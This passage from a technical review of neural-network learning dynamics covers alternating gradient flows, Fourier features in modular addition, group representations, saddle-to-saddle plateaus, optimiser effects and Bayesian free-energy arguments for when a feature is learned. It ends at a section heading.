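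The trained network had 18 neurons, just enough for six per frequency. It learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and the numerical AGF run closely matched the network's output. The neurons grouped by frequency, with their phases spread out within each group. Frequency 3 is three times frequency 1, so the pull described above could have acted here, but it did not prevent the grouping.

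The three magnitudes are far apart, which makes the predicted order more likely to hold. If two magnitudes were 10 and 9.5, their maximal utilities would differ by only 17%, and differences between the neurons' starting weights could more easily reverse the order.

### One-hot inputs and ties

Most earlier studies of modular addition used one-hot inputs, for which every Fourier magnitude equals one. When p is odd, learning any frequency then lowers the loss by the same amount, 1/p. The rule based on magnitudes therefore gives no order, so the order must depend on the starting weights.

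Within a neuron, the growth equation above leads to the lottery ticket mechanism that He and colleagues described in February 2026. The network as a whole may still learn the frequencies at different times, but their order can change between random initializations. AGF can predict the order only if it starts from the network's actual initial weights.

He et al. trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on one-hot inputs with p = 23, using AdamW and cross-entropy loss. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Each neuron used the same input vector for both numbers being added, and the phase of its output vector was twice that of its input vector. The phase-matching condition in Theorem 5.1 gives the same relation when u = v and x is one-hot.

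However, the whole network can differ from the one that AGF describes. He and colleagues proved that neurons with evenly spread frequencies and phases together approximate a "flawed indicator function", which gives the correct answer a + b the highest score but also gives 2a and 2b each a bonus half as large. Under cross-entropy, such a network still classifies every pair correctly, and scaling up its output reduces the loss further. Under the squared loss, the extra peaks at 2a and 2b are errors, and the six-neuron construction removes them by using different input phases for the two numbers.

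### Irreducible representations

Modular addition is an example of combining the elements of a group. A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element. Another example is the group D₃, which consists of the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle: three rotations (including the rotation by zero degrees) and three reflections. The order of composition matters in D₃, because rotating the triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first.

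A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group so that composing two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits it into smaller representations. D₃ has three irreducible representations:

- The trivial representation assigns the number 1 to every element.
- The sign representation assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to reflections.
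- The two-dimensional representation assigns to each element the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates or reflects the plane accordingly.

The squares of their dimensions add up to the number of elements in the group (1 + 1 + 4 = 6), as they do for every finite group. For addition modulo p, every irreducible representation is one-dimensional and maps a to the complex number e^(2πija/p) for some frequency j. Irreducible representations therefore play the role of frequencies in a general group. A vector x with one entry per group element has a Fourier coefficient for each irreducible representation. For a representation ρ of dimension n, this coefficient X_ρ is an n × n matrix.

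Marchetti and colleagues used these coefficients to analyse networks that learn to compose a sequence of k group elements. The encoding permutes the entries of x according to each element, just as modular addition shifts them. The network must output the encoding of the sequence's product. They proved that no linear network can do this when the entries of x sum to zero. A linear network adds up a separate contribution from each element. For any one fixed element, the target averages to zero over all choices of the others, so none of these contributions can correlate with the target. Their two-layer network therefore uses a polynomial activation of degree k, which contains the product of all k inputs.

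### Which representation comes first

Theorem 4.1 of their paper states that the utility is largest when a neuron puts all its weight on one irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. Among those the network has not yet learned, the winner has the highest score

‖X_ρ‖^(k+1) / (Cn)^((k−1)/2)

Here ‖X_ρ‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix X_ρ stretches a vector. The constant C is 1 if the representation is real and 2 otherwise.

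For two numbers and odd p, n is 1 and C is 2 at every frequency, so the score is proportional to the cube of the magnitude and gives the same order as before. If p is even, frequency p/2 is real and gets a score 1.41 times as high as another frequency of equal magnitude. It can therefore come before a frequency of slightly larger magnitude, and it comes first for one-hot inputs, where the frequencies would otherwise tie.

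In other groups, the rule favors lower-dimensional representations, and more strongly for longer sequences. For one-hot inputs to D₃, the sign representation always scores 1, while the two-dimensional representation scores 0.71 for two elements, 0.5 for three and 0.25 for five. The network should therefore learn the sign representation first, even though this lowers the loss by only a quarter as much as learning the two-dimensional one.

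Marchetti and colleagues tested this with sequences of two to five elements. The gap between learning the sign representation and learning the two-dimensional one grew with sequence length, as the rule predicts. However, they also increased the initialization scale from 2 × 10⁻⁷ for two elements to 2 × 10⁻³ for five, and used a lower learning rate for two elements than for the others, so the size of the gap doesn't reflect sequence length alone. According to the paper, the weak effect for two elements explains why earlier experiments had trouble detecting a preference for low-dimensional representations.

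In other experiments, networks learned the representations of several groups one at a time in the predicted order. Marchetti and colleagues made the steps visible by choosing encodings that spaced the strengths of the representations well apart and usually made the low-dimensional ones much stronger. They report that representations of similar strength tend to be learned together and that very weak ones may not be learned at all. The theorem assumes that there are no ties and that each matrix X_ρ is either zero or invertible.

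The activation also matters. In tests on cyclic groups, ReLU networks learned the representations in an order similar to that of polynomial networks. So did tanh networks for three elements and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) networks for two. With tanh for two elements and GELU for three, several representations appeared closer together in time. Near zero, tanh has no quadratic term and GELU has no cubic term, so small neurons in these two cases lack the product on which the theory depends.

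### The loss bound and its assumption

Theorem 4.3 gives the largest amount by which a group of neurons aligned with ρ can lower the loss:

C × n × (the sum of the squared absolute entries of X_ρ) / (2 × the number of group elements)

For a single frequency in modular addition with odd p, the loss drop is |Xⱼ|²/p, as in Theorem 5.2. The score depends only on the matrix's largest stretching factor, while the loss drop depends on all of its entries. Two representations with the same dimension and score can therefore lower the loss by different amounts.

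The bound assumes that the newly active neurons stay aligned with ρ while they minimise the loss. Kunin and colleagues presented this as proved for modular addition, but Marchetti and colleagues state it as an assumption and note that the gradient does not guarantee it. Their proof covers only the part of the loss that involves the product of all k inputs. The unwanted terms can still push neurons toward other representations, as with frequency 3j.

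Their experiments support the assumption as an approximation. The researchers tracked the share of each neuron's squared Fourier coefficients that belonged to its main representation. With smaller initial weights, neurons concentrated on one representation more quickly and stayed closer to it during the drop.

### Why long sequences need very wide networks

A neuron applies its activation to a sum of k numbers, one for each element of the sequence, but the task requires their product. For two numbers, a pair of squares is enough to extract it:

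z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)²

For the product of k numbers, a similar formula adds and subtracts k-th powers of the numbers' sums, taken with every combination of signs. This takes 2^(k−1) powers, and a theorem in algebra shows that no formula of this kind can use fewer. The number of powers needed for an exact product therefore doubles with each additional element.

Marchetti and colleagues proved that (k + 1) × 2^k × n^(k+1) neurons are enough to reach the loss bound for a representation of dimension n. If the activation is exactly z^k, half as many are enough, because a combination of signs and its opposite give the same power up to sign. For two numbers and a single frequency, this again gives six neurons. To learn addition modulo p for k numbers, a network with

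(k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × ⌊p/2⌋

neurons is wide enough, where ⌊p/2⌋ is p/2 rounded down. For p = 10, this is 30 neurons for two numbers, 200 for four and 1,120 for six.

The experiments tested the formula on 2,205 networks trained on cyclic groups with one-hot inputs. There was one network for each combination of 21 group sizes p from 2 to 22, 21 widths from 18 to 378, and 5 sequence lengths k from 2 to 6. Each run stopped when the loss had fallen by 99.9% or after a million steps. The width needed to succeed grew with p and k in line with the formula. Somewhat narrower networks often found good partial solutions, but their training could be unstable.

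The test is more informative for short sequences. With two numbers, 66 neurons are enough even for p = 22, so most of the networks were wider than the formula requires. With six numbers, even the widest networks were wide enough only for p = 2 and p = 3. The runs used the Adam optimiser, so they test how many neurons the task needs more directly than they test AGF's account of training.

Deeper networks can avoid the exponential width by combining two elements at a time. Marchetti and colleagues constructed a recurrent network that composes the sequence step by step, with a width that does not depend on k, and another network that combines neighboring pairs in parallel, using about log₂ k layers. These constructions show that efficient solutions exist, but they do not prove that gradient descent finds them. In one experiment, trained recurrent networks learned representations one at a time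 and developed a structure similar to that of the constructed recurrent network.

### Other explanations of the same features

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the composition of two elements of any finite group, using one-hot inputs, a quadratic activation and the cross-entropy loss. In the first stage of the training procedure, the weight vectors change direction but not length. This stage resembles the turning phase of AGF, except that no neuron activates and changes the residual.

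They proved that, for almost every random start, each neuron converges to a single irreducible representation and its conjugate. The neuron's three Fourier coefficients for that representation become rank-one matrices, as in the maximisers that Marchetti and colleagues constructed. The new proof uses an approximation to the loss that holds when the network's outputs are small, and the approximate path is proven to stay close to the true one only for a limited time.

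The directions climb an energy function with the same structure as AGF's utility. The highest energy a representation can reach is proportional to 1/√(Cn), which matches the selection rule for two one-hot elements. In experiments on S₄, the group of the 24 permutations of four objects, He and colleagues found that more neurons learned higher-dimensional representations, even though lower-dimensional ones can generally reach higher energy. They attribute this to the random start. A higher-dimensional representation has more coefficients, so it tends to begin with more of the neuron's weight, and the competition within the neuron amplifies that lead. The result also supports the correction to Theorem 5.1, because neurons could not converge to representations with lower energy if only the highest peak were a local maximum.

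The S₄ experiment measures how many neurons end up on each representation, while the selection rule concerns which representation the network learns first, so the two do not directly contradict each other. A few neurons on a low-dimensional representation could activate before a larger number on a high-dimensional one. But a larger starting coefficient also speeds up growth, which means the random start competes with the advantage the rule gives to low dimension. For two elements that advantage is small, and the random start could plausibly reverse the order.

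For modular addition and other commutative groups, He and colleagues proved that the representation each neuron learns is uniformly distributed over the nontrivial ones. So when one-hot encoding leaves the frequencies tied, a neuron is equally likely to learn any of them, and a wide network learns them all.

One can also study which trained network is best, as measured by its margin, without following the training. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. According to Marchetti and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues showed in 2023 that Fourier solutions like these have the optimal margin. Such a result can explain why Fourier features appear in the final network, but not when or in what order the network learns the frequencies.

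Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived the Fourier features from statistics of the training data rather than assuming the frequencies at the start. A probability signature is a table of conditional probabilities, such as the probability of each second number and label given the first number. For modular addition, these tables are cyclic shift matrices, which share the Fourier waves as eigenvectors. When the weights are small, each frequency follows its own equations, and the one that would become large first dominates the neuron. With one-hot inputs, the starting weights determine when each frequency would become large, which agrees with the lottery ticket account.

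Wang and colleagues add that a frequency can dominate a neuron only if, without weight decay, it would become large before a certain time, and that stronger decay makes this time earlier. They trained networks on 80% of all pairs, with 10% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training labels and got no test examples right. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.0001, it reached almost 100% accuracy on the clean training examples, the randomly labeled ones and the test examples. At 0.0005 it still generalized but no longer fitted the random labels, and at 0.001 training failed to converge. In networks with weight decay, most neurons shrank toward zero, and the few that grew were strongly concentrated on one frequency.

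AGF's length equation leads to a similar threshold if we add weight decay with coefficient λ:

dρ/dt = 3Uρ² − λρ

With weight decay of strength λ, a neuron with constant utility U grows only if its length exceeds λ/(3U). Halving a frequency's magnitude makes this threshold eight times as high, so weight decay can prevent a network from learning weak frequencies. For any fixed λ > 0, if the initial weights are small enough, every neuron starts below its threshold and the network learns nothing.

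## What sets the number and length of plateaus

AGF assumes that one neuron, or one group of neurons, leaves the neighborhood of zero at a time. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain when gradient descent does and does not behave this way. Their framework covers any layer that sums the outputs of interchangeable units, which can be neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across an input). The preprint (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) presents the framework as a complement to AGF that addresses why training resembles the AGF algorithm.

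### How a wide network can behave like a narrow one

Suppose two neurons in a network have the same input weights w and output weight a. Under gradient flow, a neuron's update depends only on its own weights and on the residual, which is the same for both neurons. They therefore receive the same updates and stay identical for the rest of training. Together they output 2aσ(w · x), which a single neuron with output weight 2a could compute. So the network of H neurons can only compute functions that H − 1 neurons could.

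The weights for which these two neurons are identical form an invariant manifold, a smooth set of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it is there. Zhang and colleagues list four conditions that each define such a set:

- Two units have equal weights. This works for any activation.
- A unit has zero weights. This requires that a unit with zero input weights outputs zero.
- The weights of two units are proportional. This works for linear units, and for ReLU units if the factor is not negative.
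- The weights of one unit are a linear combination of the weights of others. This works only for linear units.

Each condition lowers the network's effective width by one. Effective width, which Zhang and colleagues call complexity, is the number of units the same architecture would need to compute the same kind of function. In a fully connected linear network, it is the rank of the overall map. In a ReLU network, it corresponds to the number of kinks, where the slope changes. In the other architectures, it is the number of convolutional kernels or attention heads.

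### From one saddle to the next

Critical points of narrow networks reappear in wide ones. Suppose a network with one neuron has reached its best fit, with input weights w and output weights a. A network of two neurons computes the same function if both have input weights w and their output weights are γa and (1 − γ)a. Every gradient in the larger network is a multiple of one in the smaller network, so they are all zero. Fukumizu and Amari described this construction in 2000, along with the simpler one of adding a neuron with zero weights. Zhang and colleagues added two more constructions, for proportional and for linearly dependent units, and proved that all four also work in layers of deep networks.

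The best fit of a one-neuron network is a critical point of every wider network with the same architecture. Under mild conditions it is a saddle, because the wider network can use its extra neurons to lower the loss. The loss landscape of a wide network contains a hierarchy of such points, one level for each effective width.

Invariant manifolds connect the levels. At a saddle of effective width h, a suitably chosen small change to the weights breaks exactly one of the conditions above. Gradient flow then stays on a manifold of effective width h + 1 until it converges to a critical point there, usually the next saddle. A random start breaks all the conditions slightly, so the network is never exactly on one of these manifolds, and it stays close to one only if one violation grows much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found two causes of this difference in growth, each leading to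 different predictions about the plateaus.

The argument for the whole sequence is heuristic. It does not include a proof of how close the weights have to be to a manifold to reach the next saddle before drifting away. It is also unknown whether the list of critical points is complete. If it is, then at every plateau the network computes something a narrower network could compute.

### Plateaus caused by the data

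In a fully connected linear network (κ = 2 in AGF), the strongest singular mode, with singular value s₁, grows fastest, and every neuron turns toward it. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the linear approximation near the origin, when the weights along the strongest mode reach order one, those along the other modes are still of order

α^(1 − s₂/s₁)

where s₂ is the second-largest singular value. With α = 0.001, this is about 0.03 if s₂ is half of s₁. If s₂ is 90% of s₁, it is about 0.5, and the second mode is already large when the network learns the first. The data determine the ratio s₂/s₁, so they determine how clearly the steps separate.

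They also limit the number of steps. A linear map from many inputs to a single output has rank one, so a fully connected linear network with one output learns all its regression coefficients in a single drop of the loss and has only the first plateau. The diagonal network described earlier can represent the same functions but needs a separate neuron for each coefficient, so it can have many plateaus on the same data.

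Zhang and colleagues trained networks on three modes whose singular values followed a power law and summed to one. Making the values more equal shortened the plateaus, and making them exactly equal removed all but the first. AGF gives the same result if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. For singular values in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3, it predicts drops at accelerated times of about 1.8, 3.7 and 5.5. For three equal values, all the drops come at time 3, so the later plateaus disappear, but the first is longer because the largest singular value is smaller.

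In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues also trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell apart real images of two handwritten digits from MNIST. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶. The loss dropped sharply twice, as the first and second singular values of the input weights grew, while the third stayed close to zero. The second plateau was longer for digits that are harder to distinguish. The singular value that governs this plateau in the linear network is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but only 1.38 for 3 and 5.

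### Plateaus caused by the initialization

In quadratic networks and linear attention (κ = 3), a small initial lead grows into a large one, as in the earlier comparisons of two neurons. For quadratic units with one output, Zhang and colleagues derived that when the first unit's weights reach order one, the weights of all the others are still of the same order as at the start.

Plateaus can occur even when the data don't favor learning one feature before another. Earlier work on linear attention found plateaus when all the relevant eigenvalues were equal but did not explain them. The alternating gradient flows account attributes them to differences between the attention heads' starting weights.

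It also predicts that more units shorten the plateaus, because with more random starting values, the largest ones are larger and closer together. In an illustrative calculation with dv/dt = v², the simplest equation for this kind of growth, increasing the number of units from 10 to 100 reduces the typical wait for the first unit by about 40% and the typical gap between the first and second by about 80%. In a fully connected linear network, extra neurons grow along the same modes at the same rates, so they should make little difference.

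| Change | Fully connected linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons or heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| More similar singular values | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Equal singular values | Only the first plateau remains | Several plateaus remain |

The simulations confirmed every entry in this table. They also support the interpretation that plateaus caused by the data leave low-rank weights spread over all the neurons, whereas those caused by the initialization leave a few large units and many near zero. According to the preprint, the second kind of network should be easier to prune because one can delete the small units.

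### Where AGF and this framework differ

AGF divides neurons into dormant and active ones, so its critical points all arise because some neurons have zero weights. Zhang and colleagues' framework also includes saddles at which no neuron is small. For example, after the first drop in loss in a fully connected linear network, all the neurons can be large but share one direction. To apply AGF to this case, Kunin and colleagues had to use singular directions in place of neurons.

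AGF is more specific about order than the manifold framework. A linear network with ten modes could in principle pause at any of 120 maps of rank three. The manifold framework predicts that the network will pause at one of them before it reaches rank four, but Zhang and colleagues call the question of which one a "non-trivial open problem". AGF uses the utilities and the minimisation step to predict which one, though this prediction is still a conjecture for general inputs. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the next saddle depends only on the present one. The scores in diagonal networks provide a case where it does not, because a dormant coefficient keeps the growth it gained on earlier plateaus.

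The preprint and AGF agree on timing wherever both give a formula. For the first plateau of a linear network, both give (1/s₁) ln(1/ρ₀), where ρ₀ is the initial size of the weights along the strongest mode. AGF also accounts for both effects of the initialization in linear attention, since its bound on each wait is inversely proportional to the length of the longest dormant head. That length still matters when the eigenvalues are equal, and it tends to be greater when there are more heads.

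The frameworks can differ on whether each step adds a unit. In the earlier example with two correlated inputs, a diagonal network went from using only the first coefficient to using only the second, so the number of active neurons did not increase. AGF allows this because active neurons can become dormant again. Diagonal networks lie outside the manifold framework's general class because their neurons receive different inputs and are not interchangeable. But the example shows that a network can learn in steps without every step making the solution more complex.

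Tanh networks are a harder case for AGF. Small tanh neurons are almost linear and all turn toward the same direction. Linear or ReLU neurons that share a direction act as a single neuron even if their lengths differ, but a sum of tanh curves with different slopes is generally not another tanh curve. A tanh network therefore need not stay close to what one neuron could compute, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Tanh meets AGF's formal requirements, but the dormant neurons would tie for activation, and AGF has no rule for how many of them should activate. The activation x·tanh(x) is quadratic near zero, and networks using it did produce the expected steps in simulations.

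The derivation for quadratic units also conflicts with AGF's assumption that a whole group of neurons activates at once in modular addition. It predicts that one neuron grows first and the others follow, but it covers only networks with one output, so it does not apply directly to modular addition. Even if the neurons did activate separately, the others could follow the first so closely that their smaller drops in the loss would look like one, because most of the frequency would still be in the residual to drive their growth.

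### Larger starting weights

Both frameworks describe the limit of vanishingly small starting weights, which no real network reaches. As the starting scale α grows, the steps fade because the second mode is already larger when the first drop occurs. Its size at that point is about α^(1 − s₂/s₁), so when s₂ is half of s₁, raising α from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the size from about 0.03 to 0.3.

When Zhang and colleagues increased the scale of the random starting weights, the plateaus became shorter and the network's path passed farther from the saddles. At intermediate scales the plateaus were faint, but the network still learned solutions in roughly increasing order of complexity. With weights large enough for the kernel regime, the path no longer passes near the saddles.

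The size of the weights matters less than their distance from an invariant manifold. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large, low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell exponentially at first because the network did not start near a saddle. It then reached a plateau and kept falling in steps. AGF does not cover this run because no neuron starts near zero.

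When the starting weights had exactly the rank the task required, the loss fell quickly and smoothly, although the network still learned a low-rank solution. An exponential loss curve can therefore accompany feature learning, though researchers often take it as a sign of lazy training. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the distance to manifolds of low effective width determines how strongly a network learns features.

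### Batch noise and finite steps

Gradient flow uses the average gradient over all the data, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from small batches and takes finite steps. The noise from small batches does not necessarily remove the plateaus. The MNIST runs above used batches of 64 images, and their loss curves were noisy but still had clear plateaus and drops.

However, noise can greatly lengthen a plateau. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* for a network with two ReLU neurons and weight decay. They first trained the network for a time T on a task that one neuron can solve, which made the two neurons almost proportional. They then switched to a target that requires the neurons to point in opposite directions.

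Two ReLU neurons separated by a small angle δ respond to the same inputs, except for those in a thin wedge with probability δ/π. Only inputs in the wedge push the neurons apart. On all other inputs, both neurons receive the same linear update, and weight decay draws them closer together. Gradient flow averages over every input, so it always includes the push from the wedge. SGD includes it only when a batch contains an input from the wedge, and the wedge becomes thinner until that happens.

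With a weight decay of λ, gradient flow separates the neurons after about λT/(2/π − λ), which is 0.085T for λ = 0.05. SGD with step size η can stay near the proportional state for a time exponential in 1/η. This happens with high probability once T exceeds a multiple of log(b/η), where b is the batch size. For any fixed T, SGD with small enough steps behaves like gradient flow, so it fails to separate the neurons only if the steps are small and training on the first task is long.

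In a simulation with T = 400, η = 0.001 and batches of 16, training with the exact average gradient separated the neurons close to the predicted time of 34. Four SGD runs never sampled an input from the wedge and made no progress. The theorem does not concern small random weights, and its guarantee covers only about 1% of random starts. Still, it shows that gradient flow can give a badly wrong estimate of how long a network stays near an invariant manifold. The result does not address the order in which features are learned, because the second task has only one feature left to learn.

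Noise in the labels can instead bring a network into the regime where it learns features. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started a wide linear network from large weights, so that ordinary training would have been lazy. At every step they randomly added σ or −σ to the label. The noise makes the output weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the input weights. After a number of steps proportional to 1/(σ²η²), the network leaves the lazy regime, and its neurons then align with the true solution.

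Halving the step size quadruples the number of steps needed and so doubles the training time in gradient flow units. The effect disappears in the limit of infinitely small steps, so a theory based on gradient flow does not capture it. Because the network in this analysis has a single output, it has only one mode to learn, and the result does not show whether label noise would also produce a staircase or preserve its order.

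### Muon and the loss of order

Changing the optimiser can reverse the order in which modes are learned. *To Use or not to Use Muon* covers linear networks trained with spectral gradient descent, the simplified form of Muon, which makes every mode of a weight matrix grow at the same rate. If both layers start near zero, each has a weight of about t in every mode after time t, so their product is about t². A mode of strength s is therefore learned at about time √s. A mode of strength 4 takes twice as long as a mode of strength 1, whereas under gradient flow it takes a quarter as long. Spectral gradient descent also removes the plateaus between modes.

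*To Use or not to Use Muon* tested the full Muon optimiser on a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits. Each image also contained one bright pixel whose position revealed the label, so the network could rely on the digit, the pixel or both. Accuracy on images with a misleading pixel indicated which it was using. The network relied on the digit alone for much longer with SGD than with Muon. When trained with Muon, it started to use both features early, and the pixel had more influence on the final network than the digit.

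Which behaviour was better depended on the pixel's brightness. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel when it was faint, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to become the stronger feature, because SGD then learned the pixel first.

Another experiment in the paper connects the path of training to the final solution. A linear network was trained to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 possible pairs. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted those pairs perfectly. SGD found a hidden layer of rank four, the dimension of the underlying task, and the network also worked on the 35 unseen pairs. Spectral gradient descent found a higher-rank solution and did poorly on unseen pairs. AGF's utility measures growth under gradient flow, so it cannot predict the learning order for an optimiser that makes all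 modes grow equally fast.

### More layers

With three or more layers, a neuron's effect on the loss also depends on the weights in other layers, so we cannot compute a separate utility for each neuron. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, by Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, treats all the weights together. An escape direction is a combination of weights that grows in a straight line away from the origin. Its escape speed replaces utility, and the length of the whole weight vector follows an equation like AGF's, with κ equal to the number of layers.

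The main theorem of *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* concerns the fastest escape direction. In layer ℓ, the share of the squared singular values outside the largest one is at most

8c / (√ℓ − c)

where c depends on the data and the escape speed. Deep layers are therefore close to rank one, and their ReLUs have almost no effect. The first few layers can have higher rank, and the paper gives a data set for which the first layer has rank two. This differs from linear and two-layer ReLU networks, where every layer has rank one in the first escape.

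The bound falls below one only when ℓ exceeds 81c². If the escape speed is half the general upper limit set by the data and the initial gradient, c is about 2.4, so the theorem gives no information about the first 450 or so layers. The low rank it describes may well appear much earlier. The theorem also does not establish that a random start finds the fastest direction, and it covers only the first saddle. The paper conjectures that later saddles raise the "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of dimensions that the function's intermediate representation can pass through.

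Evidence for the later saddles comes from simulations in which Zhang and colleagues trained deeper versions of their linear, ReLU, convolutional, quadratic and attention networks on small synthetic tasks. All the networks learned in steps, and the effective width of the first layer was one on the intermediate plateau and two at the end.

Depth affects the timing of the steps more clearly than their order. Four-layer networks with a skip connection, which carries a signal past one or more layers, still learned in steps, but the steps came sooner. The skipped layers could stay near zero while the others learned. A network that skipped two layers behaved like a two-layer network, whose escape time is of order log(1/α), compared with α⁻² for a four-layer network without the skip. For α = 0.001, the escape time is about 7 with the skip and a million without it, ignoring constant factors.

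### Do smooth loss curves hide many small steps?

Many loss curves on natural data show no plateaus. Kunin suggests that the drops overlap, which would reconcile these curves with AGF, but this is a hypothesis, and most of its direct support comes from linear networks.

In the high-dimensional limit studied by Martin and colleagues, the steps merge but the order stays the same. At accelerated time τ, the remaining loss is half the sum of the squared strengths of all the modes weaker than 1/τ. This sum falls in steps when there are only a few modes, and smoothly when their strengths form a continuous range. Their simulations with 500 input dimensions closely followed the smooth prediction even when the starting weights were extremely small. In their networks with 24 and 96 dimensions, the steps became sharper as the starting weights shrank.

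A rough calculation shows that the steps would be visible only if the weights were extremely small. A mode of strength 1 takes about 2.2 units of time to rise, as in the one-neuron example. If the next stronger mode has strength 1.01, the two drops are about 0.01 × log(1/α) apart. They become distinct only when this gap exceeds 2.2, so α must be below about 10⁻⁹⁶. A network with a hundred features of similar strength would therefore have a smooth loss curve at any scale a researcher is likely to try.

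The smooth CIFAR-10 curves that Kunin reported are therefore at most weak evidence against the hypothesis. They don't support it either, because kernel training, a low-rank start and an optimiser such as Muon can all produce smooth curves without a sequence of saddles. Telling these cases apart requires measuring something other than the loss, such as whether the singular values of the weights grow one after another. Zhang and colleagues measured this on MNIST, but with two digits there were only two steps to find, and both were already visible in the loss.

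## The Bayesian price of an added feature

AGF predicts the order in which gradient flow learns features. Bayesian statistics gives another order, based on how much data it takes to justify each feature. Adding a feature improves the fit, but it also requires more of the weights to take particular values. With little data, the improvement may be too small to offset this added constraint.

### Posterior, marginal likelihood and free energy

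Bayesian inference starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over the network's weights that we choose before seeing the data. The likelihood of the weights w is the probability density of the n observed labels if w were correct. In regression, we usually compute it by assuming that each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product to integrate to one gives the posterior, which measures how plausible each choice of weights is after we have seen the data.

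The number we divide by when rescaling is the marginal likelihood. It is the average of the likelihood over the prior:

marginal likelihood = the integral of e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) over all w

L(w) is the negative log likelihood per sample, which replaces the loss. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the integral. We can compute it for one region of weight space, such as the networks that have learned feature A but not feature B. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability, and a difference of 3 between two regions means odds of about 20 to 1. A region can have low free energy because its best weights fit the data very well, or because a large share of its weights fit fairly well.

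Because L is a log likelihood, it depends on the noise. If the noise has variance σ², L equals the squared loss we have used so far, divided by σ², plus a constant. A feature that lowers the squared loss by 0.01 lowers L by 0.01 when σ² = 1 but by 0.04 when σ² = 0.25. In a task with exact targets, such as modular addition, there is no noise to measure, so we choose σ² when we set up the model.

### Watanabe's approximation

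Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, showed that for large n the free energy is approximately

n × loss + λ log n

The loss is taken at the best weights in the region, the logarithm is natural, and λ is the learning coefficient. Drton and Plummer (2013) explain in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* that the full formula also has a smaller term, −(m − 1) log log n, and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Here m is a whole number called the multiplicity.

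The coefficient λ measures how quickly good solutions become rare as we demand a better fit. Near a minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of weights with loss within ε of the lowest value. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ as the exponent in V(ε) ∝ ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors. With n samples, only weights with loss within about 1/n of the lowest value contribute much to the marginal likelihood. Their volume is about n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

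In a regular model, every parameter has its own effect on the predictions, and the loss is bowl-shaped near its minimum. Each of the d parameters must then lie within about √ε of its best value, so V is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ is d/2. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard tool for comparing statistical models, uses this penalty.

Neural networks are not regular, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The neuron f(x) = uvx has two weights, so half its parameter count is 1. But if the correlation s between input and target is not zero, every point on the curve uv = s fits equally well. Only the distance from this curve affects the loss, so V is proportional to √ε and λ is ½. A flatter minimum lowers λ further. For example, Lau and colleagues give the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which has two parameters but a λ of ¼.

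Drton and Plummer illustrated the effect with a mixture of two bell curves, which has three parameters. They simulated between 50 and 100 observations and computed the marginal likelihood numerically. When the data came from two bell curves, their estimate of 2λ was 2.98, close to the parameter count of 3. When the data came from only one, the estimate was 1.62, close to the theoretical value of 1.5. The learning coefficient λ therefore depends on the function that generated the data as well as on the model.

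### When a feature is worth adding

Suppose that a feature lowers the loss by ΔL and raises λ by Δλ. It changes the free energy by

−nΔL + Δλ log n

The feature is worth adding once this change is negative, which happens when

n / log n > Δλ / ΔL

The left-hand side increases with n for n above 3, so every feature with a positive loss drop ΔL enters once n is large enough. If features are independent, meaning that the loss drop and added complexity Δλ of each do not depend on which others are present, they enter in decreasing order of ΔL/Δλ.

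The following hypothetical example does not come from the literature. Feature A lowers the loss by 0.01 and adds 1 to λ, while feature B lowers the loss by 0.02 and adds 4 to λ.

| Samples | Free energy change from A | Free energy change from B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | +1.2 | +14.9 |
| 1,000 | −3.1 | +7.6 |
| 2,000 | −12.4 | −9.6 |

Feature A enters near n = 650 and feature B near n = 1,460, even though B lowers the loss twice as much. If the noise variance were a quarter as large, both loss drops would be four times as large, and A would enter near n = 120 and B near n = 280. The order would stay the same because changing the noise variance scales both drops by the same factor.

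These sample sizes are rough. The approximation leaves out bounded terms, and a difference of 1 in those terms would delay A from about 650 samples to about 760. The data are also random. For a small true effect in a regression with Gaussian noise, the gain in total log likelihood has mean nΔL and standard deviation about √(2nΔL). At 650 samples, A's mean gain is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so A could enter much earlier or later in a particular data set.

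If the features are not independent, we have to compare whole sets of them. At each n, the posterior favours the set that minimises n × loss + λ log n. If we plot each set's loss against its λ, only sets on the lower convex boundary can be favoured at any n. The posterior can therefore skip an intermediate solution and add two features at once, even if each of them lowers the loss.

### What one more rank costs

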